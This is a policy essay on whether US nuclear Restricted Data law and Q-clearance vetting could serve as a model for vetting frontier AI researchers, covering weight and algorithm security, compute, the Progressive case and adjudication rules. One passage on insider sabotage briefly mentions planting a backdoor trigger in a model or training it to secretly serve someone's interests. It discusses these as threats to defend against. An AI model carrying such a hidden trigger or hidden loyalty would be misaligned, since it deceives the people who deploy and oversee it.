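# Nuclear security clearances and Restricted Data as a model for vetting AI researchers

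## Why AI researchers are compared with nuclear weapons scientists

The United States has controlled knowledge of nuclear weapons by law since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act defines a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material inside them and the use of that material for energy. Under an interpretation known as "born secret", this information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. Anyone whose job involves Restricted Data needs a security clearance, an official decision that a person may receive classified information.

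Some researchers and officials now want a similar system for people who develop artificial intelligence (AI), especially at frontier AI companies (the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general models). Others think it would damage the research it is meant to protect.

AI researchers are usually compared with nuclear weapons scientists because of what the two technologies could do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts AI in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological technology, because it will add to a state's power and could also cause mass destruction. The paper recounts how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. One person could hold that idea in his head, but turning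 it into a bomb took the Manhattan Project, which consumed 0.4% of US GDP according to *Superintelligence Strategy* and employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). What vetting researchers could achieve depends largely on how far AI resembles Szilard's idea and how far it resembles the industrial effort that followed.

### The nuclear system in outline

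The nuclear system restricts a category of information, vets the people who seek access to it, and continues to monitor them. Through classification, the government treats the information as secret and limits who may have it. To decide whether to grant a person clearance, investigators look into the applicant's life, and an official then weighs their findings and grants or refuses access, a step called adjudication.

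A technology company's ordinary background check on a new hire covers criminal records and past employment. As *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment and social media, and it may include a polygraph. If the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, has serious doubts about someone, the case can go to a hearing before an administrative judge. Under the department's *Defense Nuclear Security* guidance, the individual must then show why the clearance should stand.

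Officials continue to monitor people after granting them a clearance. They now do this through continuous vetting, checking records all the time instead of reviewing each person every few years. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people can see only the information their own work requires. This limits the damage from insiders, people with authorised access who could steal, leak or sabotage.

### Weights, algorithmic secrets and skill

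An AI company might want to protect its model weights, its algorithmic secrets and the skill of its staff. Attempts to secure each of these have very different results.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. They are stored in files that can run to terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and let most employees work without access to them. Anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them, which is why security planners discuss purpose-built data centres with armed guards and no connection to outside networks. Even with these protections, once a company sells access to a model, a rival can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation.

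Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made an early case for state-grade security at AI companies, named them and model weights as the "two key assets" in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024). In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found the secrets much harder to contain than weights. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories at once, and range in size from a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code to a single compact idea. Experts at the study's workshop pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues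 saw no strong link between such an idea's value and how easy it is to defend.

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, while someone who steals a method must first train a model with it, which takes chips, data and capable engineers. The method then improves every later model they train as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained far more useful.

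Skill is the ability to develop the next method, tell a promising experiment from a dead end, and get a large training run to work. Researchers take it with them when they move to a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer to disclose a particular trick, and classification could make the disclosure a crime, but neither removes what the engineer has learned about doing the work. A company can therefore lock up its weights and the written part of its algorithmic secrets, but it must rely on the people who know the rest.

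### Why people have become an object of control

US policy first targeted chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which states could control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because chips are physical goods that a government can try to track. Knowledge can't be tracked this way, so attention has turned to the people who have it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but cases involving employees are easier to find. A US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get American IT jobs. Gekker and colleagues cite both examples in support of deeper vetting. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that in October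 2026 an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI led to new calls for tighter control of employees' access. Public cases are a poor sample because they leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

Federal controls on AI have begun to cover people as well as hardware. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Because Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, it suspended the models for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department withdrew the demand on June 30. Khawam and Schnabel, who recount the episode in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), note that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter had listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies could offer AI companies.

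### Eight chips and the case for controlling expertise

There is also a technical argument for considering more than chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing power researchers had needed to invent the methods that modern models use. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the main training phase of two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the computing operations in its experiments and estimate the capacity of the hardware.

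About half of the innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Frontier models of 2025 took the equivalent of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s to train, according to Barnett. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older, weaker chips. Some methods needed more hardware, including ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, which took the equivalent of about fifty H100s, although its experiments used very little computation in total.

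Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, discusses the finding and adds that a cluster of eight H100s is small enough to be "effectively undetectable". But Scher also notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to push the frontier must still test them at scale, and large tests are easier to detect. Most of Barnett's own caveats also suggest that research may need more compute than the finding implies. The count covers published successes and leaves out failed attempts, later validation and everything the closed companies don't publish. The requirements are also rising, and on the trend Barnett found, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would use them more carefully than researchers had to for the published work.

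The argument for controlling expertise depends on whether a group can train capable AI with modest computing power. If it can, chip controls are less effective, and controlling the people who know how to do it matters more. Barnett's finding supports that premise only indirectly, because inventing a method on eight chips doesn't show that a powerful model can be trained on eight chips. But better methods can reduce the computing power that training requires. According to the RAND study, they halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace held and the methods were available to anyone who wanted them, a training run that needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years.

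That calculation probably overstates what a small laboratory can do. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the gain depends on scale: large developers benefit more than small ones from the same innovations, and limits on computing power might slow the innovations themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which even much better methods yield only limited advances until a developer has the chips to exploit them. DeepSeek, the usual example of doing more with less, can be cited for either view. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but that figure excluded earlier research, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

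Small developers catch up largely by using methods that spread through the whole field, so they could catch up much more slowly if leading companies kept their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges this but says they would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped altogether. On that account, vetting researchers would delay small developers, and the delay may be worthwhile.

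The argument also depends on humans continuing to do the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of it, and perhaps all. Until then a secret project needs experts and chips, but afterwards it needs only chips and a copy of a sufficiently capable model, neither of which a clearance system for humans would monitor.

### What vetting would be for

Proposals to vet AI researchers tend not to distinguish between three aims: stopping foreign theft, stopping sabotage and preventing dangerous research. A system built for one aim may be of little use for another.

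The clearance process is best suited to preventing foreign theft. Investigators look for debts, foreign ties and anything else a foreign intelligence service could use to bribe or coerce a person. Preventing theft would still hold back a rival country less than some supporters hope. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) listed insiders among the ways Chinese companies might acquire American methods. But she warned that policy would go wrong if it assumed Chinese advances rest solely on theft, because Chinese scientists are themselves innovative.

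An insider can sabotage an AI model without working for a foreign buyer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes the case of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a company's model training by altering code, and a search for foreign contacts might well find nothing on such a person. The harm could also stay hidden, since an insider might plant a backdoor, a concealed trigger that makes a model misbehave, or train the model to secretly serve someone's interests. Need-to-know may help more here than any background check. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends splitting the filtering of training data among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole process.

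Stopping dangerous research is a different aim, because even a loyal researcher with a spotless record may be doing it. Scher writes about an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and includes secret state projects, established companies and lone academics among the possible violators. A clearance that only decides who may enter a company's offices would not stop most of them. It would have to work as a licence to do the research anywhere. The nuclear precedent is weaker on this point than it looks, since the United States cleared its weapons scientists so that they could build weapons.

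The nearest current example comes from code-breaking. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, is considering rules that could require clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to a Reuters report summarised in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the agency's request. The NSA has pushed back on those reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Reuters also noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

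### The main views on copying the system

Aschenbrenner wants security strong enough to resist a hostile state because he expects AI to become every intelligence agency's top priority. Scher cites the "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for keeping research ideas from spreading, which would be one of many measures in an international halt. Gekker and colleagues would adapt the nuclear and defence model, either by giving full clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or by using parts of the clearance investigation without issuing a formal clearance. Khawam and Schnabel would vet employees more strictly the more they can access. They would not exclude people by nationality, since roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

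Sceptics worry most about talent and speed. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. RAND reviewed seven American security regimes, including the nuclear industry's, and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness.

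Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier work on protecting weights, answers that the harshest rules need to apply only to small groups, because most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the weights of its best model. This is a good answer for weights but a weaker one for algorithmic secrets. Nevo and colleagues concede in the later RAND study that protecting what people know and discuss means restricting the daily work of many more people.

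## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret from its creation

American physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before their government showed any interest. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. By February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, was asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. He could not reach an agreement with the French group, some Americans objected, and the effort failed that year. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. Delayed papers would eventually appear under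 their original dates, so their authors would still get credit.

In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, Arvin Quist writes that the most important paper the physicists withheld was probably one on carbon. It showed that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor and keeps the chain reaction going. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result. This is good evidence for secrecy, but the benefit depended on luck, because the Germans made the mistake themselves and withholding the paper only left it uncorrected.

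Other results were still published. The Princeton physicist L. A. Turner withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor, but soon afterwards scientists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which contained a clue to the same method. The British protested through their embassy. Withholding papers could also reveal the secrecy itself. A Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

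### "All data"

Congress nearly passed a looser law after the war. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and one witness told them that science and practical know-how were mixed "in indescribable confusion". Then, in February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in Canada and the United States, and the members who wanted tight control prevailed. The Atomic Energy Act became law on August 1, 1946. It moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and put nearly all nuclear information into a new category called Restricted Data.

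Congress adopted the current definition in 1954. It begins with "all data" and does not require that the government own the data, that their release would do harm, or that they be unpublished. It then lists the three subject areas, including the "design, manufacture, or utilization" of weapons. Special nuclear material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The born-secret reading is based on the fact that the definition does not require an official to classify the data first.

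Quist notes that the Act never calls Restricted Data "classified", but readers infer that it is because the Act describes how to declassify it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), doubts that the drafters foresaw the born-secret reading. McMahon presented the fixed definition as a limit on officials, who could shrink the category but never enlarge it. Born secrecy made less practical difference at first, because the government controlled the uranium, the laboratories and almost everyone who worked in them, so nuclear information nearly always originated inside a secret programme.

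The United States classifies everything else, such as war plans and diplomatic codes, under executive orders, which a president can issue and revise without Congress. The Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information dates the split between the two systems to 1946. Under an executive order, information starts out unclassified. To classify it, an official must find that its disclosure could damage national security, choose a level of secrecy and decide how long the secrecy will last. The official can do this only for information that the government owns, commissioned or otherwise controls. For Restricted Data, officials decide only whether the information fits the definition and how high its level should be. They set no end date, and a classification manual in the Federation of American Scientists' online library gives the duration as "indefinite".

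In one notable exception, officials have allowed researchers to work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method shows real potential to produce useful quantities of nuclear material.

### The 1954 Act and the nuclear industry

By 1953 American companies wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology abroad under a programme called Atoms for Peace. Neither was practical while nearly everything about reactors was secret. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept the definition of Restricted Data nearly the same. It added the word "design" to the part about weapons and changed "fissionable material" to "special nuclear material" to cover fusion fuel.

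The larger change was to the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could declassify only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act allows release "without undue risk", so officials can accept some risk if they think the benefits justify it. Congress also told the commission to keep reviewing its secrets for information it could release. In 1955 the commission began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data for civilian business. It also introduced the L clearance, a level below the full Q clearance, for companies' access to less sensitive data. Some of those companies later produced Restricted Data of their own.

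The 1954 Act also created what officials now call Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified. Quist reports that the name has confused many people who handle the information, because it suggests the information is no longer secret. The category mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their explosive yield, where they are deployed and how many there are. The commission and the Defense Department could move such information out of Restricted Data if both agreed that ordinary military security would protect it. Soldiers could then use it with military clearances. Without some such arrangement, they would have needed special nuclear clearances to learn basic facts about the weapons they were expected to use.

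### How officials release a secret

The Department of Energy inherited these powers in 1977. Under its 1998 rules, one official decides whether new information fits the definition, and another decides whether to declassify it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the rules call for release, although Quist questions whether the Act permits such a generous standard.

To judge the risk, officials consider whether a release would help another country develop or improve weapons or produce the materials for them, whether it would damage American diplomacy, and what other countries already know. FAS's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, a chapter of the same classification manual, calls protecting what adversaries know "usually a waste of time and money". In 1953 the commission's director of classification, J. G. Beckerley, said it was pointless to withhold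 reactor data once other nations were publishing similar data. The chapter applies the same reasoning to anything a rival could work out with about a person-year of effort or less, since secrecy might slow American development more than the rival's.

The department neither confirms nor denies published statements on classified subjects, because one adversary may know a fact that others don't, and an adversary who has only guessed it would like confirmation.

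Beckerley's principle is advice to officials and gives no one else a right to publish. On the born-secret reading, a fact that every foreign laboratory knows is still Restricted Data until the government declassifies it, and passing it on can be a crime. The offence covers anyone who has the data "lawfully or unlawfully", according to the official text in govinfo's *Communication of Restricted Data*, so it applies to private citizens as well as spies. Someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The 1946 Act also allowed the death penalty, which Congress removed in 1969. FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data* gives a maximum of ten years for someone who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way. Counsel Stack's *Receipt of Restricted Data* contains a separate provision under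 which acquiring the data with intent to do harm can also bring a life sentence.

A lesser offence covers people who knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorised person. It applies to present and former officials, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees, and to anyone who conspires to pass on or receive the data (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2277*). The maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500, according to the official text from govinfo.

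### The Progressive case

For three decades, private parties confronted with these rules mostly complied. When the commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The government has gone to court against a private party that refused to comply only once, in 1979.

*The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, had commissioned the freelancer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no clearance. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them what he was working on. He pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors hoped to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate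 on nuclear weapons but hid little from anyone determined to find out.

In late February the magazine sent the department the manuscript and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and on March 8 the government sued for a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. American courts presume such orders to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to impose one on newspapers that had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

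In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren set out both sides' arguments. The magazine's lawyers said that everything in the article was already public and that any harm was conjecture. The government answered that some of it had never appeared anywhere, and that even public facts could become dangerous once a writer selected and connected them. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the design in the manuscript was not in the public literature. For the defence, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that a competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. Warren relied on written statements and heard no cross-examination. Morland, who wrote the article, and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to promise silence. Their lawyers accepted clearances and could not tell their clients what they learned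 in the closed hearings.

Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm, and credited Morland with the skill to ask the right questions. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb "in the basement", since it takes a large industry and a team of able scientists, but he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid "blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly letting the magazine publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly silencing it would damage press freedom in a way that later courts could repair.

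He called this the "disparity of risk" and compared the article to information about troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could stop people from publishing. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were history and no specific statute prohibited their release. He granted a preliminary injunction on March 26.

A weakness of this argument is that if the feared harm is large enough, almost any probability of it will outweigh a reporter's rights, and a judge hardly needs to ask how likely it is. The government had argued that publication would raise the risk of other countries getting the bomb, or getting it sooner. Warren went further and found that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the industry a country would need before it could build one.

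According to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), Warren offered to appoint mediators before issuing the injunction, but the editors refused, saying that their First Amendment rights were not negotiable. Warren regretted having to set what might be "a dangerous precedent".

A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it and another report by mistake and left both there. Both sides agreed that one of the two reports contained all three of the ideas that the government regarded as the essential secret. In June Warren nevertheless refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that an official's error did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them.

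Meanwhile, a group of Argonne scientists complained in a letter that the government's own sworn statements in the lawsuit had in effect confirmed that Morland was right, which no one could have learned from unclassified sources. The department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it anyway. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing his own design, which he had worked out from public material. A Wisconsin newspaper published his letter on September 16. The government abandoned the case, and the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal on October 1. Morland's article appeared in November. The following year, the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone.

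No higher court has ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are created. Warren's decision was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and he based it on the harm he expected from this particular article. He also said he would have granted the injunction even if the Act had not existed. His ruling therefore gives little guidance on a case where the data are harmless or widely known but nobody has declassified them. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, maintains that the opinion is still a precedent for later classification decisions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a model for classifying AI research, and any attempt to do so would raise the unresolved question again.

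### A private citizen's discovery

Suppose a physics teacher who has never worked for the government uses published books to correctly work out a secret detail of a nuclear warhead. This is legal, because the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. On the born-secret reading, however, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, even if she doesn't know it. Quist notes the odd consequence that she could have created information she is not allowed to possess, because she lacks a clearance and a need to know.

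She might send the notes to the Department of Energy and ask whether she is right. Under the 1998 rules, the department can classify privately generated information only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy personally decides to in writing. A Secretary first did this in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The requirement protects her from an overcautious junior official, but it fits poorly with born secrecy, since notes that were secret from the start would not seem to need anyone's decision.

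If she emails the notes to a friend, her liability depends on her state of mind. She risks life imprisonment if she means to help a foreign government, and up to ten years if she has reason to believe the notes will help one. Neither penalty applies if she believes the notes are just a harmless puzzle. The milder offence applies mainly to people with government ties and probably doesn't cover her, although its conspiracy wording is broader.

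Posting the notes online would be riskier for her. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating Restricted Data, and foreign weapons designers could read the notes on a website. If the department has already written to warn her, she will find it hard to argue that she had no reason to expect harm. The government could ask a court to stop her before she posts anything, and the judge would face the constitutional question that the Progressive case left open.

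In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government treated the result as classified. In the 1960s, officials running the Nth Country Experiment had given Q clearances to two scientists who were to attempt a bomb design, because whatever they came up with would be secret.

### What secrecy delayed, and the part played by fissile material

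Secrecy can make a rival spend more time and money. FAS's *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* cites a 1970s estimate that a warhead designed to attack hardened structures cost the United States about $10 million to develop, but would have cost about $2 million for a country that knew which approach had worked. The chapter also quotes a National Academy of Sciences panel, which thought the most important fact about a technology was probably that it exists, a fact the United States disclosed about the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

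Secrecy also delayed the Americans. The wartime project enforced strict compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their work. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that this was why American scientists had failed to realise in 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who talked to one another more freely, worked it out and told the Americans in 1941. Szilard believed that without compartmentalisation the United States could have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He disliked the rules and nobody can test his claim, but the secretary of the civilian research council that first imposed strict compartmentalisation also said later that it had not been necessary.

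Evidence on the other side comes from the years between 1955 and 1978, when the government declassified a great deal of nuclear information, partly to help industry. Quist reports that some of it helped foreign weapons programmes more than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. Officials believed they could not reclassify what they had released, so in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some of it as sensitive but unclassified information.

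Even so, it is hard to say how much secrecy limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country that wants one also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in 1945 that obtaining this material had been the hardest part of making the bomb. Producing it takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. In 1946 Congress assumed that helping other countries build reactors would help them build bombs. The 1954 Act allowed such help in exchange for safeguards, or checks to stop a country from diverting the material to weapons. Quist reads this as accepting that some countries would divert material anyway. One American official said in 1965 that the peaceful programme had made the extra cost of a weapon "very low" for a technically capable country.

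Warren argued that the secret of the hydrogen bomb was hard to obtain because only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. But the weapon also required an industry to build it, as Warren knew, and that would explain much of the delay. Mark and Scher suggest more cautiously that the success of Restricted Data "may be indirect". The most useful secrets were probably those about producing fissile material, because they made the hardest step in building a bomb even harder. Secrecy about design was easier to get around, as Morland and Hansen found, but neither could have built a bomb with what he knew.

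## How a person is judged for a Q clearance and watched afterwards

Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from Restricted Data until the government has investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and decided that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". Private contractors run the weapons laboratories and employ most of the scientists, so the section also requires each contractor to promise in writing to deny uncleared people access to the data.

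Officials can sometimes shorten or avoid the wait for an investigation. They can give someone access before it is finished if they find this "clearly consistent with the national interest", and they can rely on an investigation that led another agency to grant a clearance. In a declared war, or after a disaster caused by an enemy attack, they can put people to work before finishing the investigation. If an investigation raises doubts about someone's loyalty, the FBI must conduct a fuller one.

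Section 145 also directs officials to match the depth of an investigation to the importance of the data, which is roughly how the Q and L clearances differ. An L, which corresponds to an ordinary Secret clearance, is enough for Restricted Data marked Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy. Data marked Secret or Top Secret require a Q. According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, applicants for a Q go through the same tier of investigation as applicants for a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government, so access to Restricted Data marked Secret requires a Top Secret investigation.

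Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Energy had nearly 121,000 employees with Q or L clearances under continuous vetting in September 2026. Q holders are probably the majority, since Wellerstein put their number at 92,177 in April 2021.

### From a job offer to a clearance

Suppose a weapons laboratory offers a job to a physicist who became an American citizen six years ago. Her retired parents live in China. She owes $30,000 from a year without work, and she smoked cannabis in graduate school. She can't apply for a Q clearance herself, so the laboratory has to sponsor her by showing the Department of Energy that the job requires one.

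The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about her homes and jobs over the past ten years, her relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. The government has used the same set of forms for more than 30 years and is slowly replacing them with a simpler one. Small errors delay the process. In the spring of 2026, investigators sent back 2.9 percent of submissions, and each took an average of 12.5 days to correct, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee the reform of federal vetting.

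Most applicants' cases go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. Its investigators compare the physicist's answers with police, court, credit and employment records. They also interview her and talk to former colleagues and neighbours, who may know things that aren't in any record. Some jobs also require a polygraph, a test whose accuracy scientists dispute. Officials can't reject her solely on an examiner's reading of the charts, but they can withdraw an employee's access for refusing a required test.

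The investigators send their findings to the Department of Energy, where an adjudicator must reach "a comprehensive, common-sense judgment" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 710* (2016). Any doubt counts against the applicant, but if the investigation finds nothing derogatory, the adjudicator must decide in the applicant's favour without requiring proof of loyalty.

A Q clearance makes a person eligible to see Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data, but need-to-know still applies, so a colleague with the same clearance must refuse to show them a design they don't need for their work. The Department of Energy also sorts its most sensitive weapon data into numbered "Sigma" categories, which require separate approval.

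### How officials weigh relatives, debt, drugs and lies

Federal agencies all apply the same 13 guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy for the whole government. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) cover allegiance, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that could count against an applicant and facts that could offset them.

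Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person. They consider how serious any troubling conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was at the time, whether someone could use it to put pressure on her and whether she is likely to repeat it. They can refuse a clearance over one serious problem or several small ones that together suggest poor judgement. Mental health counselling alone cannot count against her. There is "no positive test for allegiance", according to the adjudicative guidelines, so adjudicators look for warning signs.

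The physicist's parents are likely to be her biggest difficulty. The adjudicator has to decide whether her ties to them create a "heightened risk" that someone could pressure or persuade her to help a foreign government. Having relatives abroad is not disqualifying in itself. It matters which country they live in, especially if it is known to seek secrets from Americans, and what they do there. An applicant can offset the concern by showing that contact is casual and rare, which few people could claim about their parents, or that her loyalties in the United States are deep enough that she would put its interests first. The physicist would point out that her parents never worked for the Chinese state and that her husband, home and career are American, but adjudicators could still reasonably disagree about whether to clear her.

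The guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin, but the emphasis on where relatives live has some of the same effect. If her parents had retired to Canada, the adjudicator would probably have spent little time on them.

Debt worries adjudicators because a person short of money may be tempted to sell secrets, and because unpaid bills can be a sign of poor self-control. They are more forgiving if the cause was outside the applicant's control, such as a lost job or a medical emergency, and she has since acted responsibly. The physicist has a good case because she lost her job and is keeping to a repayment plan, but she would have a poor one if she had run up the same debt by gambling and hidden it. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since it may come from a foreign intelligence service.

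Any misuse of a controlled substance raises a concern, including using cannabis in a state that permits it. The adjudicator may overlook the physicist's drug use because it was long ago and she has stopped. She can help her case by signing a statement that she accepts losing her clearance if she uses drugs again. A statute known as the Bond Amendment bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully or is addicted to one. For access to Restricted Data, it also excludes people who have served more than a year in prison for a crime or were dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, unless an agency grants a waiver.

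A false answer may do more damage than the fact it conceals. If the physicist leaves out her cannabis use and a former roommate mentions it to an investigator, she has turned a minor problem into a deliberate deception. She can repair the omission by disclosing the use promptly, before anyone confronts her. An applicant who refuses to answer questions will normally be denied a clearance.

This severity has a practical reason. Applicants supply much of the information that officials use to judge them, so the process works best on people who are honest or who lie badly. Investigators find little evidence against a careful liar who has no debts, no criminal record and friends who suspect nothing.

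An adjudicator who has concerns can sometimes still grant the clearance, with a warning if the problem is minor, or with an exception that goes on the person's record if it is more serious but manageable.

### The citizenship rule

The physicist could not have applied before she became a citizen, because Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for citizens. Naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as those born in the country. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant, although hiding a foreign passport might.

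The order has an exception for foreigners with special expertise. An agency with a compelling reason can give such a person limited access to classified information for a specific project. The agency must be able to investigate the past ten years of the person's life, and it can share only what the government would be willing to release to the person's own country.

For Restricted Data, that last condition is hard to meet. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can share the data with another country only through a formal agreement for cooperation, such as the one the United States and Britain made in 1958. A British weapons scientist can therefore discuss with American colleagues some warhead designs that are off limits to a Chinese citizen who is a permanent resident and has lived in California for twenty years.

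### Challenging a refusal

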